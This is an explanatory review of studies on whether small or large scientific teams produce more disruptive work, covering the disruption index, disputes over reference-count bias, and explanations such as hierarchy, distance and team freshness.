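The evidence from software is the weakest of the three. Programmers do not cite one another's projects, so Wu and colleagues counted it as a citation when a main contributor to one project had copied another project's code. Of the scored projects, 69% had the maximum score of 1, so the score does little to distinguish between projects.

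The last column uses percentiles, or each work's rank among all the others, because the scores are clustered tightly around zero. The average review article scored −0.0009, and the average paper cited in those reviews scored 0.0008. That gap of 0.0017 separates the 46th percentile from the 77th. If 1,000 later papers cite a paper or its references, the same gap amounts to fewer than two of them changing which of these they cite. A fall of 30 percentile points in the middle of the ranking may therefore mean very little, and the most disruptive papers are more informative.

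### How much disruption falls as teams grow

Teams of one to ten people write 98% of papers, so comparisons between one author and 50 also matter less than they seem to. Among solo papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors, which made solo papers about six times as likely to be highly disruptive. Wu and colleagues also say that solo papers were 72% more likely to be highly disruptive, but that figure compares them with the 5% expected if team size made no difference.

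Citations followed a different pattern. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than that same baseline to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, while solo authors were about as likely to do so as teams of five. The difference in disruption between small and large teams was also greater among highly cited papers, where small teams produced the most disruptive work and large teams the most developmental.

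Disruption fell with team size in every period and in about 90% of disciplines. Wu and colleagues also fitted a separate trend for each of 10,907 journals and found the same decline in 86% of them. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which the data did not cover. The finding is therefore least secure in computer science, which includes most AI research.

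For patents, the direction of the effect seems to depend on whether one counts citations added by applicants or by examiners. Funk and Owen-Smith had found a very slight tendency for patents with more inventors to be more disruptive (a correlation of 0.02). Wu and colleagues counted only applicants' citations, on the reasonable grounds that examiners tend to add competing inventions rather than the ones a patent builds on. In an earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they reported that disruption fell with team size when they used applicants' citations and rose when they used examiners'.

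### The same people in small and large teams

Large teams might score lower only because the scientists who join them are less original. To test this, Wu and colleagues used a program to match papers to authors, then checked whether the same person's papers were less disruptive when written with more coauthors. The comparison also controlled for year of publication and broad field.

Disruption still fell as teams grew. The 2017 draft, which used a smaller set of authors, gives the clearest figures. Across all scientists, each additional team member lowered the score by 0.00027 on average. In comparisons between each scientist's own papers, the drop was 0.00018. So about two-thirds of the effect remained, and the other third came from differences between the people who work in small and large teams. The effect is tiny in absolute terms, as expected when nearly all scores are close to zero.

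A check against researchers' registered publication lists found that about a fifth of the papers the program grouped under one person belonged to somebody else. A more serious problem is that one person can do very different kinds of work. A doctor might write a speculative essay alone and then become the fortieth author of a clinical trial. Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by analysing the words in titles and abstracts, and the result held, but they acknowledged in the draft that this might miss detailed differences between projects. The comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern is due only to who joins large teams, but it cannot show that coordination is the cause.

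### What small and large teams cite

Small teams drew on older and less popular work. Among solo papers, 7.2% were in the 5% that cited the oldest ideas, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. The typical difference was more modest. For papers published in 2010, the average age of a reference fell roughly in proportion to

m^(−0.07),

where m is the number of authors. By that formula, the references of a ten-person team would be about 15% younger than those of a solo author.

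Large teams more often built on recent papers that were already highly cited. They may choose recent work because all their members know it and agree that it matters, but the data do not show how any team chose. Ignorance of older work is an unlikely reason, as Wu and colleagues note in the draft, because ten people have surely read more than one person has.

These habits probably explain some of the difference in disruption scores. In a University of Chicago statement, *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* (2019), Wu compared a disruptive paper to the moon blocking out the sun in an eclipse. A forgotten paper from 1960 is easier to eclipse than last year's most famous one. When a team builds on famous work, many later authors cite that work too, which increases B and R and moves the score down or towards zero. Critics have argued that the number of references in a paper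 explains the whole pattern.

### How long recognition takes

The work of small teams also took longer to attract attention. Wu and colleagues measured the delay with the "Sleeping Beauty index", which is high for papers that receive few citations for years and then many. The average percentile on this index was twice as high for teams of one or two as for teams of ten.

Disruptive papers were also slow to gain citations, whatever the size of the team. They tended to have fewer citations than developmental papers within ten years of publication, but more citations after more than 30 years. Developmental papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1% for the first 20 years, but by 30 years disruptive papers were more likely to be. Disruptive papers were also more likely to be among the least cited 10% over nearly every period.

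This delay makes it risky to judge teams on recent papers. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, compared papers with similar numbers of references and citations. Larger teams appeared more disruptive when they counted only the first five years of citations, but less disruptive when they counted ten years or more. A funder that reviewed its grants after five years could easily conclude that the small teams had achieved less.

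### Conclusions for funding

Wu and colleagues concluded that science policy should support teams of many sizes. They doubted that grants for small teams would be enough, because small teams with government money did not seem to be as disruptive as other small teams. Among the 477,702 papers they examined from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged support from major agencies in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams.

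They suggested that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that scientists may write cautious proposals because they expect this, or that a team may feel bound to a plan after winning money for it. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also do not show that the grants changed anyone's research, since agencies may have picked teams already doing developmental work.

The 2017 draft recommended that governments, companies and charities support small teams, but the version published in 2019 recommended only that they investigate what small teams contribute. Evans was blunter in the University of Chicago's statement, arguing that a funder should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank", meaning that it should pay for many small, unconnected projects and expect most of them to fail.

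Wu and colleagues called both small and large teams "essential to a flourishing ecology of science and technology". Some questions need an enormous collaboration, such as the one that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Owen-Smith, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small ones to take risks.

Wu and colleagues also believed that large teams depend on small ones for ideas that they can develop. They selected 2,640 papers by teams of up to three people that had been slow to gain attention but eventually became highly cited. Over time, a growing share of the citations to these papers came from larger teams. That may be partly because large teams took up the ideas, but the share would probably have grown anyway, since the proportion of all papers written by more than three people rose from 9% in 1954 to 63% in 2014.

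## The dispute over whether the finding comes from counting references

Wu and colleagues tested their 2019 result in many ways, but they did not check whether small and large teams cite different numbers of papers. A long reference list tends to lower a paper's disruption score, so if larger teams cite more, their work could look less disruptive even when it is just as original. Two papers from October 2026 disagree about this, with one concluding that large teams are actually more disruptive and the other defending the original finding.

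### How an extra reference changes the score

Take again the paper that 30 later papers cite alone (F) and 10 cite together with its references (B), while 60 cite only the references (R). Its disruption index, (F − B)/(F + B + R), is 0.2. If its authors had listed one more reference, a well-known article, the score would probably have been lower for two reasons:

- Some of the 30 papers in F will also have cited the well-known article. If six did, they move to B, and the score falls to (24 − 16)/100, or 0.08.
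- Other papers will have cited the well-known article but not the authors' own. If there are 100 of these, R rises to 160 and the score falls again, to 8/200, or 0.04.

The research is the same in both cases, and only the reference list differs. An extra reference can only move papers from F to B and add papers to R, so a positive score can only fall or stay the same. A negative score may rise, because a larger R brings it closer to zero. With F = 10 and B = 30, for example, raising R from 60 to 160 changes the score from −0.2 to −0.1. Long reference lists can therefore make both strongly developmental and strongly disruptive papers harder to identify from their scores.

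Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rewrote the index to separate the two effects:

DI = D / (1 + K), where D = (F − B)/(F + B) and K = R/(F + B).

D depends only on the papers that cite the work itself and lies between −1 and 1. K has no upper limit and grows roughly in proportion to the number of references, since each new reference brings in the papers that cite it. The average reference list grew from nine references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s, so scores would have drifted towards zero even if scientists had remained as original as before.

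This drift is one reason to be careful with the claim by Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) blamed the decline on old database records with no references, which automatically get a disruption score of 1. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, Park and co-authors replied in August 2026 that a large decline remains in their critics' own data.

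The objection applies to team size only if larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that they do overall. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references and papers with ten or more authors averaged 43.1. In the 1980s, however, solo papers averaged slightly more, 24.7 against 22.3. Solo authors write many papers with very short reference lists and presumably some with very long ones, which raise the average. The short lists matter most for the disruption score, because Huang and Xie found that the average score drops steeply up to about 30 references and then stays close to zero.

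### Petersen and colleagues' case against the 2019 result

A change at one journal offers a fairly clean test of whether the length of a paper's reference list affects its disruption score. From 2011, authors publishing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* could choose a longer, online-only format. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) compared 18,644 articles in the two formats. Editors handled both formats in the same way, and the articles had similar team sizes and citation counts. The online articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others. Their scores were closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the entire gap. The gap was small, though, and authors who wanted more space may have had a different kind of result to report.

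Petersen and colleagues also simulated citation networks. The simulated papers contained no ideas, yet their average disruption score fell as reference lists lengthened. When the researchers stopped the lists from growing, the average score began to rise.

The same team then measured the effect of team size among papers with similar numbers of references. The 2023 study used three million papers from 1990 to 2009 and counted citations from the first five years after publication. With other factors held constant, going from five references to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06, while going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01. The 2025 study compared each of 7.8 million articles from 1,000 journals with others from the same journal and year. Larger teams again scored slightly higher, but the difference between two authors and 25 was 0.09 of a standard deviation (the usual measure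 of how widely scores vary), which Petersen and colleagues considered too small to matter for policy.

### The reply about citation windows

In their 2025 reply, Lin and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2019 study, listed 13 checks that the study had made. None of them was for the number of references, so the critics were right on this point.

The reply objects instead to counting only five years of citations, which would miss much of the delayed recognition of small teams' papers. When Lin and colleagues reran both of their critics' statistical models, which hold reference and citation counts constant, they found that the advantage shifted from large teams at five years to small teams after about ten.

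They first compared papers from different years, using 2015 papers for the five-year count and 1995 papers for the 25-year count. Because papers published 20 years apart could differ for many reasons, they repeated the comparison on 676,831 papers, all from 2005, and found the same switch between five years and twenty. This is the best evidence that reference counts don't explain the whole pattern, because small teams scored higher in the long run even against papers with similar reference lists.

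### An outside comparison of 320 models

By this stage the two sides were using different databases, citation windows and statistical controls, which made it hard to tell why they disagreed. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran all 320 combinations of the disputed choices on the same 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005.

On the same data, a model like that of the 2019 study gave small teams the advantage and a model like that of Petersen and colleagues gave large teams a very slight one. Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant advantage for small teams and 38 showed one for large teams. The most influential choices were these:

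| Choice | Average change in the effect of one extra author (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Comparing papers by the same person | −0.0075 |
| Holding citation counts constant | +0.0049 |
| Holding reference counts constant | +0.0013 |
| Counting all citations up to 2023 instead of five years' worth | +0.0017 |
| Counting a later paper in B only if it cites at least five of the references | +0.0077 |

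A minus sign means that the choice makes large teams look less disruptive. The results in the table don't fit either side's argument well. Reference counts are central to the critics' argument, but they made little difference. Longer citation windows also made little difference, and on average they moved the result slightly in favour of large teams, whereas the reply by Lin and colleagues suggests they would do the opposite.

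The sample may have hidden part of the effect of reference counts. Leibel and Bornmann left out papers with fewer than ten references because missing data often distort those papers' scores, but the score also changes fastest when reference lists are very short. The sample is also unusual because they kept only papers whose references were all in the database, about 2% of the total. Four-fifths of the remaining papers were in biology or medicine.

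They then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, such as those that did not compare papers by the same person or that counted only five years of citations. In 58 of the remaining 60, small teams had a significant but tiny advantage. Each extra author lowered the score by less than 2% of a standard deviation. On the average estimate, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, compared with a gap of 30% between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that in practice small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive work.

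Half of those 60 models held reference counts constant and half did not, because it is unclear which is right. A small team whose idea has few predecessors has little to cite, so its short reference list is a consequence of its originality. Comparing its paper only with others that have short lists would remove part of the difference the comparison is meant to find. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of the physicist Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper, which cited only six works but introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a scientist's publication record, and launched a new line of research. But if a list is short because the journal limits its length, or because the authors didn't bother to cite more, failing to adjust for its length gives the paper an undeserved advantage. Both kinds of short list surely exist, and the databases don't distinguish them.

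### Equalising the reference lists

Huang and Xie dealt with the problem more drastically, by deleting references from 47,134,871 publications in OpenAlex, a free database of research, before recalculating the disruption index. Solo authors had the most short reference lists, so Huang and Xie left solo papers unchanged and deleted references at random from the rest until the distribution of list lengths was the same for every team size.

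Before the deletions, disruption fell as teams grew, both with two years of citations and with all of them. After the deletions, it rose with team size for every citation window.

The method behind this reversal is not neutral between small and large teams. Suppose a ten-author paper loses half of its 30 references, including the work it mainly built on. Later papers that cite both will now seem to cite only the ten-author paper, so they move from B to F. Solo papers keep all their references. The comparison is fair if the deleted references were mostly padding, but if they were real predecessors, it makes large teams look more disruptive than they are. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references by itself raises scores and changes which predecessors a paper appears to have. They present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index rather than proof of cause and effect.

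They also shuffled the links between papers at random while keeping almost exactly the same number of references and citations for each one. No paper in such a network can be meaningfully disruptive, but about 85% of the usual decline in score as reference count rises remained. This shows that the index can fall for purely arithmetical reasons. It doesn't quite show that arithmetic causes 85% of the decline in the real network, because shuffling leaves hardly any papers in B. The artificial decline therefore comes from the growth of R alone, whereas Huang and Xie think the shift from F to B mainly causes the real one.

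The sample excludes papers that nobody has cited, as studies of disruption generally do. This removed 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Uncited papers have disrupted little, if anything, so excluding them makes solo papers look more disruptive relative to papers by large teams.

### Scoring a paper against one reference at a time

Huang and Xie devised a different score that avoids deleting anything, the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references as if that reference were the only one, then averages the scores. The formula stays the same, but for a given reference r, F counts the later papers that cite the paper but not r, B counts those that cite both, and R counts those that cite r but not the paper. Huang and Xie estimate the average from 30 references drawn at random, with repeats allowed. An additional reference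 adds one more score to the average, so R does not grow with the number of references as it does in the ordinary index.

Large teams are more disruptive on this measure. The average 1D rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The paper's supplement gives a smaller rise of 0.019, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the direction is the same. Disruption rose with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

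To check that 1D measures something real, Huang and Xie tested whether it could pick out famous breakthroughs. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.

| Collection of recognised papers | Papers tested | AUC of the disruption index | AUC of 1D |
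|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prizes | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The figures for 1D are impressive, and some for the older index are poor. An AUC of 0.26 means that the ordinary paper had the higher score about three times out of four. Huang and Xie also tested the number of references alone. Its AUC ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, so 1D is not just a count of references.

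Much of 1D's success could still come from citation counts. A paper with more citations tends to get a higher 1D, even if later authors treat it in the same way. Suppose 90 other papers cite one of a paper's references, and nobody cites that reference together with the paper itself. If the paper has ten citations, its score against that reference is 10/100, or 0.1. If it has 100 citations, the score is 100/190, or 0.53. Prizewinning papers usually have many citations, as do papers by large teams, to a lesser degree. Testing citation counts alone on the same collections would show how much 1D adds to them.

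Prizes also reward importance, which is different from disruption. Huang and Xie argue that large teams must be good at disruptive work because they win so many prizes. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same period and broad area of science. But a committee may honour a team for completing an old research programme as well as for starting a new one.

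### The sodium experiment scored twice

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues argued that 1D cannot identify important developmental work. Their main example was the 1995 paper on the sodium condensate, which scores −0.55 on the ordinary index but +0.61 on 1D.

The two indices differ so widely because the sodium paper's score depends heavily on which reference it is compared with. Lin and colleagues scored it against each of the 12 journal articles in its reference list. It scored −0.59 against the earlier rubidium experiment, which has over 5,000 citations, because most people who cite the sodium paper also cite the rubidium one. It scored +0.89 and +0.96 against two articles on methods of trapping atoms, which have roughly 350 and 150 citations. 1D gives each of these two articles as much weight as the rubidium experiment.

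Scores against obscure references are almost bound to be positive. Let N be the number of papers that cite the paper being scored, a the number of those that also cite a given reference, and b the number that cite only the reference. The score against that reference is

(N − 2a)/(N + b).

This is negative only if a is more than half of N, and a cannot exceed the reference's total citations. So a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never give the paper a negative score, however closely the paper builds on that reference.

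Suppose a paper has 100 citations and five references. Eighty of the papers that cite it also cite its most famous reference, which another 1,000 papers cite without it. The score against that reference is −60/1,100, or about −0.05. Each of the other four references has 20 citations, ten of them from papers that also cite this paper, which gives a score of 80/110, or about 0.73. The average is about 0.57, so 1D makes the paper look highly disruptive, whereas the ordinary index would be negative because four out of five citing papers also cite its main predecessor.

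This seems to happen to Nobel-winning papers. Of the 107 that the ordinary index scored as developmental, 106 had a positive 1D. That result shows only that the indices disagree, since nobody had independently classified all 107, though Lin and colleagues take it as proof that 1D misclassifies them. Still, a measure that scores nearly every important paper as disruptive is of little use for telling disruption from development.

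The reasoning also implies that 1D should rise as lists get longer, if the additional references are mostly obscure. Lin and colleagues found this rise among 9.4 million journal articles, even when they compared teams of the same size. Huang and Xie also found a rise across much of the range, but they attribute it to differences in what longer lists contain, and claim only to have removed the arithmetical penalty. Both sides thus agree that 1D varies with the number of references. Since larger teams cite more, some of their higher 1D may come from their longer lists, which is the reverse of the original objection. Huang and Xie also defined a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references and should be less affected by this problem, but their results for team size use the unweighted version.

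Lin and colleagues reproduced part of 1D's success with prizewinners by ignoring the sign of the ordinary index, so that −0.5 and +0.5 both became 0.5. In a comparison of Nobel-winning papers with 50,000 others, this raised the index's AUC from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Since the AUC rose even though the change removed the distinction between disruptive and developmental work, it is a poor guide to which index measures disruption better.

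### Where the evidence stands

The two sides disagree about whether the ordinary index depends on the number of references. Huang and Xie found that the index falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, while Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend among papers by teams of the same size. Different samples may explain some of the disagreement. Huang and Xie included any publication with at least five references, and about 14% of their eligible papers had between five and nine. Some of those are probably editorials or comments rather than research. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles.

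An earlier paper, *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), offers a theoretical reason why list length might not matter much. It showed that a paper's most cited reference receives, on average, about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. A paper's score therefore depends mainly on how it compares with that one reference, and adding a few obscure references hardly changes R. This is a good argument about any particular list, but as Petersen and colleagues had argued, a longer list is more likely to include a famous paper in the first place. Given the arithmetic and the comparison of journal formats, it would be surprising if list length made no difference. The average score could also stay flat despite an effect, because a larger R moves both positive and negative scores toward zero.

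Lin and colleagues compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references to show that the 2019 finding does not depend on how many references a paper has. In each group, teams were more likely than solo authors to write a paper in the most developmental 5%, and teams of ten or more were especially likely to. This comparison is better than deleting references because the papers in each group already had equally long lists. The result supports the view that large teams develop existing ideas.

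It does not show that small teams disrupt more. Highly cited papers tend to have scores further from zero in either direction, and large teams' papers have more citations, so large teams could be overrepresented at both ends of the scale, as Nobel-winning papers are. The obvious next step is to compare the most disruptive 5% in the same way, holding the number of references and citations constant. This would be more informative than another estimate of the average effect, because the most important difference in the 2019 study was among the most disruptive papers, and such a difference can exist even when the averages are nearly equal.

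For now, the claim that large teams do more developmental work is better supported than the claim that small teams do more disruptive work. The average difference in disruption is probably small, and its direction depends on the measure. Huang and Xie give good reasons to distrust a simple comparison of scores, but their own index has too many problems to show that large teams are more disruptive.

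Citation analysis alone is unlikely to settle the dispute, because each side can blame the other's index. A better test would be to have experts in many fields sort important papers into disruptive and developmental ones, without seeing the number of authors or any score. The survey of 20 scholars in the 2019 study was a small step in this direction. Lin and colleagues report that the ordinary index separated the papers these scholars considered disruptive from those they considered developmental with an AUC of 0.83. Calculating 1D for the same papers would be an easy start.

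A larger survey should draw highly cited papers at random, instead of letting the experts choose them, and have several experts judge each one. Researchers could then see which index agrees with the experts. They could also compare the team sizes of the two groups within each field and period, without using a disruption index.

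## Whether coordination explains the difference between small and large teams

If large teams do produce more developmental work, coordination is only one possible reason. Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist, favoured it, telling The Conversation that a small, committed group is more likely to make a breakthrough than a large one that can't really coordinate. But large teams might also take on different projects, have more to lose, or consist of people who have worked together for too long. Huang and Xie, who think large teams are more disruptive, say their own result could reflect topics, resources or who chooses to collaborate.

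The explanations predict different things, so researchers can partly tell them apart. The table's last column shows which explanations involve a coordination cost.

| Why large teams might do more developmental work | Prediction | Coordination cost? |
|---|---|---|
| They form for projects that are developmental anyway | The gap shrinks between teams doing similar work | No |
| More money and more careers are at stake | Small teams with a lot to lose are cautious too | Partly |
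| Many people have to agree on the idea | Work is safer when more members help to choose it | Yes |
| Hierarchy silences junior members | Flat teams disrupt more than hierarchical ones of the same size | Yes |
| Distance impedes the exchange of half-formed ideas | The same team disrupts less after its members move apart | Yes |
| Lasting teams repeat themselves | New teams disrupt more, whatever their size | No |

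### Projects that need many people

Some projects would be developmental whatever the size of the team. More than 1,000 authors reported the detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted a century earlier. James Evans, the senior author of the 2019 study, told The Conversation that this "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history". One scientist with the same detector and unlimited time would have written an equally developmental paper.

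Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested that something similar happens with ordinary ideas. A few people start working on an unconventional idea, and if it survives their first tests, it attracts money and more scientists. Team size would then depend on how mature an idea is, and having a larger team would not itself make the work less disruptive.

The kind of research matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues added each article's subject matter to their statistical model, the model's fit improved roughly tenfold. But even among review articles, they found that those by several authors were substantially less disruptive than those by a few. Reviews don't require big experiments, so big experiments can't be the whole explanation.

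Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, looked more closely at what teams choose to build on. They checked whether the works in a paper's reference list cite one another. If many do, the paper probably adds to an established line of research, and if few do, it brings together ideas that had been separate. Their score for "knowledge independence" is

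KI = (i − j) / (i + j),

where j is the number of references that cite another work in the list and i is the number that don't. A paper with ten references, three of which cite others in the list, scores (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

Using a database of 53.8 million publications, Yu and colleagues found that papers with higher KI were more disruptive. Small teams, teams in one place and newly formed teams tended to have higher KI, and the link between team size and disruption was weaker among papers with the same KI. In a regression that put all the variables on a common scale, the coefficient was 0.43 for KI and −0.008 for team size.

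Part of the link between KI and disruption may come from how citations work. If a paper's references all belong to one close-knit literature, later authors in that field will tend to cite several of them along with the paper, regardless of what the paper contributed. The result is also consistent with coordination costs. A team of ten may build on a familiar literature because it was assembled to do that, or because its members could agree on nothing else. Evans leans towards the second explanation, saying that a large group has to find a common denominator, which tends to be "yesterday's hits".

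### Money and careers

John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that people in small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers depend on the outcome. This is plausible, since a senior professor can recover from a failed experiment, but a project with eight doctoral students has to produce something that each of them can publish.

The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. Small teams with grants were no more disruptive than large ones in the 2019 study, and Yu and colleagues found that funders tended to support papers with low KI. But funders may simply prefer such projects. A proper test would vary how much similar teams stood to lose, which none of these studies did. Walsh also found it interesting that the difference appears even between one author and ten. The sums at stake in such teams are often modest, so money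 is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Hierarchy

A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations a large team needs, but it may also leave most members with little say in the research. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied this in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, using statements of who did what on 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PLOS ONE* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted authors as leaders if they had done tasks such as conceiving, supervising, interpreting or writing. The lead ratio is the share of a paper's authors who were leaders, so a ten-author paper with two leaders scores 0.2. A higher ratio means a flatter, less hierarchical team.

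Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a program to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015, using clues such as the authors' seniority and their place in the author list. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the ratios from the statements, which makes them useful but rough.

Flat teams produced more novel and less developmental work than hierarchical ones. Flat teams' papers received fewer citations in the first 10 years but more after 20. The differences remained when Xu and colleagues compared the same person's work in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting members published more in flat ones.

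Xu and colleagues say the causality remains unclear. As in the 2019 study, comparing papers by the same person does not rule out that differences between projects could determine both the hierarchy and the result. If hierarchy is a cause, it probably does harm by hindering communication. For example, a technician may notice something odd that would have changed the project, but have no part in deciding what it means.

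Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked at 141,550 papers in PLOS journals and counted only the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". Among teams of similar size with similar numbers of references, those with a larger share of such members produced less disruptive papers. Disruption was about 2.8 percentile points lower when three quarters of the team had done this work than when one quarter had. The result pointed the same way when they matched teams by size, field, year, the experience of the people who conceived the work, and other factors, but such matching can't ensure that two teams had equally risky projects.

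Both findings could be true. Junior members may improve a project when they help to interpret and write up the results, while a large group choosing the initial idea may settle for a safe one. This study gives some support to the idea that groups make cautious decisions, which otherwise had little evidence behind it.

However, the measurements are less reliable than the sample sizes suggest. Xu and colleagues put the average share of leaders at 43% in *PLOS ONE*. Zhao and colleagues counted only one kind of leadership task, which should give a smaller share, but their average across PLOS journals was 54%. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the broad definition again and found that more than three quarters of the authors were leaders on about half of papers from outside East Asia. The samples overlap heavily, so the three groups probably processed the statements differently.

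Liu and colleagues' main finding was that hierarchy varies between countries. Leaders made up less than half of the authors on 45% of Chinese papers, compared with 20% of American ones. Differences in team size explained only about a sixth of the gap between East Asia and other regions, so a large team evidently doesn't have to be very hierarchical. Hierarchical teams were more common in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, and in East Asia they were especially common among papers backed by the main science funders.

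Hierarchy may not be harmful on balance. *Centralization or decentralization?* (Luo and Tong, 2024), a survey of 76 company teams, found that unequal power helped innovation by improving coordination but hurt it by causing conflict. The benefit was greater when members considered the inequality legitimate.

### Distance

Of these explanations, distance relates most directly to coordination, because people in different cities have fewer chances to talk. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) used 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare on-site teams, whose members all worked in one city, with remote teams spread over two or more. The share of papers with a disruption index above zero fell from 28% for on-site teams to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart on average. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%. The share was already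 down to 24% for papers by remote teams within a single time zone, so time differences can't account for most of the fall.

In a simple comparison, remote teams' papers were 4.8 percentage points less likely to be disruptive than on-site teams' papers, but most of that gap came from other differences between the teams. It shrank to 0.9 points (19.5% against 20.4%) when Lin and colleagues compared each scientist's own papers and controlled for team size, period, field, experience and the mix of disciplines.

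In the same model, each additional author lowered the chance of a disruptive paper by 1.5 points. Adding a fifth author to a team of four therefore made more difference than spreading the team over several cities. Distance cannot be the main reason that large teams score lower. The model did not control for the number of references, though, so the figure for team size may be too high.

Author contribution statements suggest how distance might matter. Lin and colleagues found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both on-site and remote teams. These scientists helped to conceive the research on 63% of their on-site papers but only 51% of their remote ones, while their share of the experimental work barely changed. In remote teams, two equally cited authors conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In on-site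 teams, the figure was about 34% however unequal the two were. Junior scientists in remote teams may miss the early discussions, since a half-formed idea is easier to talk about in person than to put in an e-mail.

This account is hard to reconcile with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because if work is less disruptive when more people conceive it, remote teams should have an advantage. Lin and colleagues do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the disruption index. Remote teams introduced a new scientific concept in 0.32% of their papers, compared with 0.40% for on-site teams, although this was a simple comparison.

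Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, came closer to isolating the effect of distance. They compared the work of exactly the same group of authors before and after a member moved to another institution. The chance that a team's work was in the most disruptive tenth fell by 0.6 percentage points after a move, from about 10%, and by the fourth year the fall was more than 2 points. The moves were not random, and a scientist who takes a new job may also lose interest in the old project, but this is still the best evidence that a coordination cost makes research less disruptive.

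Chen and colleagues also tested whether better communication reduces the harm. In their model, teams lose 1 percentage point in countries without broadband and about half a point where there are 30 subscriptions per 100 people, though this result is only weakly significant. They found no clear penalty after 2010 and a small advantage for separated teams after 2015, which they attribute to tools such as Zoom and Slack. However, those papers had only a few years to collect citations, and changing the length of the citation window has already reversed the apparent effect of team size. Lin and colleagues found a more modest change, with the penalty falling from 1.3 points in the period up to 2000 to 0.8 points afterwards.

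### New and lasting teams

Coordination should be hardest among people who have never worked together, because they don't yet know one another's vocabulary, habits or reliability. If coordination were the main obstacle to disruptive work, new teams would do badly, especially large ones.

*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in 482,566 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2010. A team's freshness is the fraction of its members who had never written a paper with any of the others. In a team of four where only two members had written a paper together before, it is 0.5.

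Fresher teams were more disruptive whether they had two, four or eight members. Disruption fell with team size among teams with a freshness of zero, as in the 2019 study, but rose with size among completely fresh teams. Only 4.6% of eight-author teams were completely fresh, compared with 54% of pairs, so Zeng and colleagues suggest that large teams may look less original because so few of them are fresh. Their results for chemistry and computer science were similar.

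They do not claim that freshness is the cause. Someone with an unusual idea may look for new collaborators because the old ones can't help with it. A group of eight physicists with no earlier joint papers is rare enough to be unusual in other ways. In the regression by Yu and colleagues, freshness had almost no relationship with disruption among papers with the same KI. New teams may do better simply because they draw on less connected ideas.

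Chen and colleagues found further evidence that teams become less likely to produce disruptive work the more years they publish together. They think teams often begin with a new idea and then spend years making small improvements to it. A scientist working alone can do the same, so this is not a coordination cost. The remedy would be new members or new problems.

Two other results from Lin and colleagues' model fit poorly with a simple coordination explanation. Teams that mixed disciplines were 1.1 percentage points more likely to produce disruptive work, and teams that included people with few collaborators in common were 0.6 points more likely. Both kinds of team should find it harder to coordinate, but they may well gain more from the variety of their ideas than they lose from that difficulty.

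### Which explanations would apply to AI researchers

The choice of project would matter just as much if AI researchers did the work. An AI system that analysed the gravitational-wave data would still be testing Einstein's prediction.

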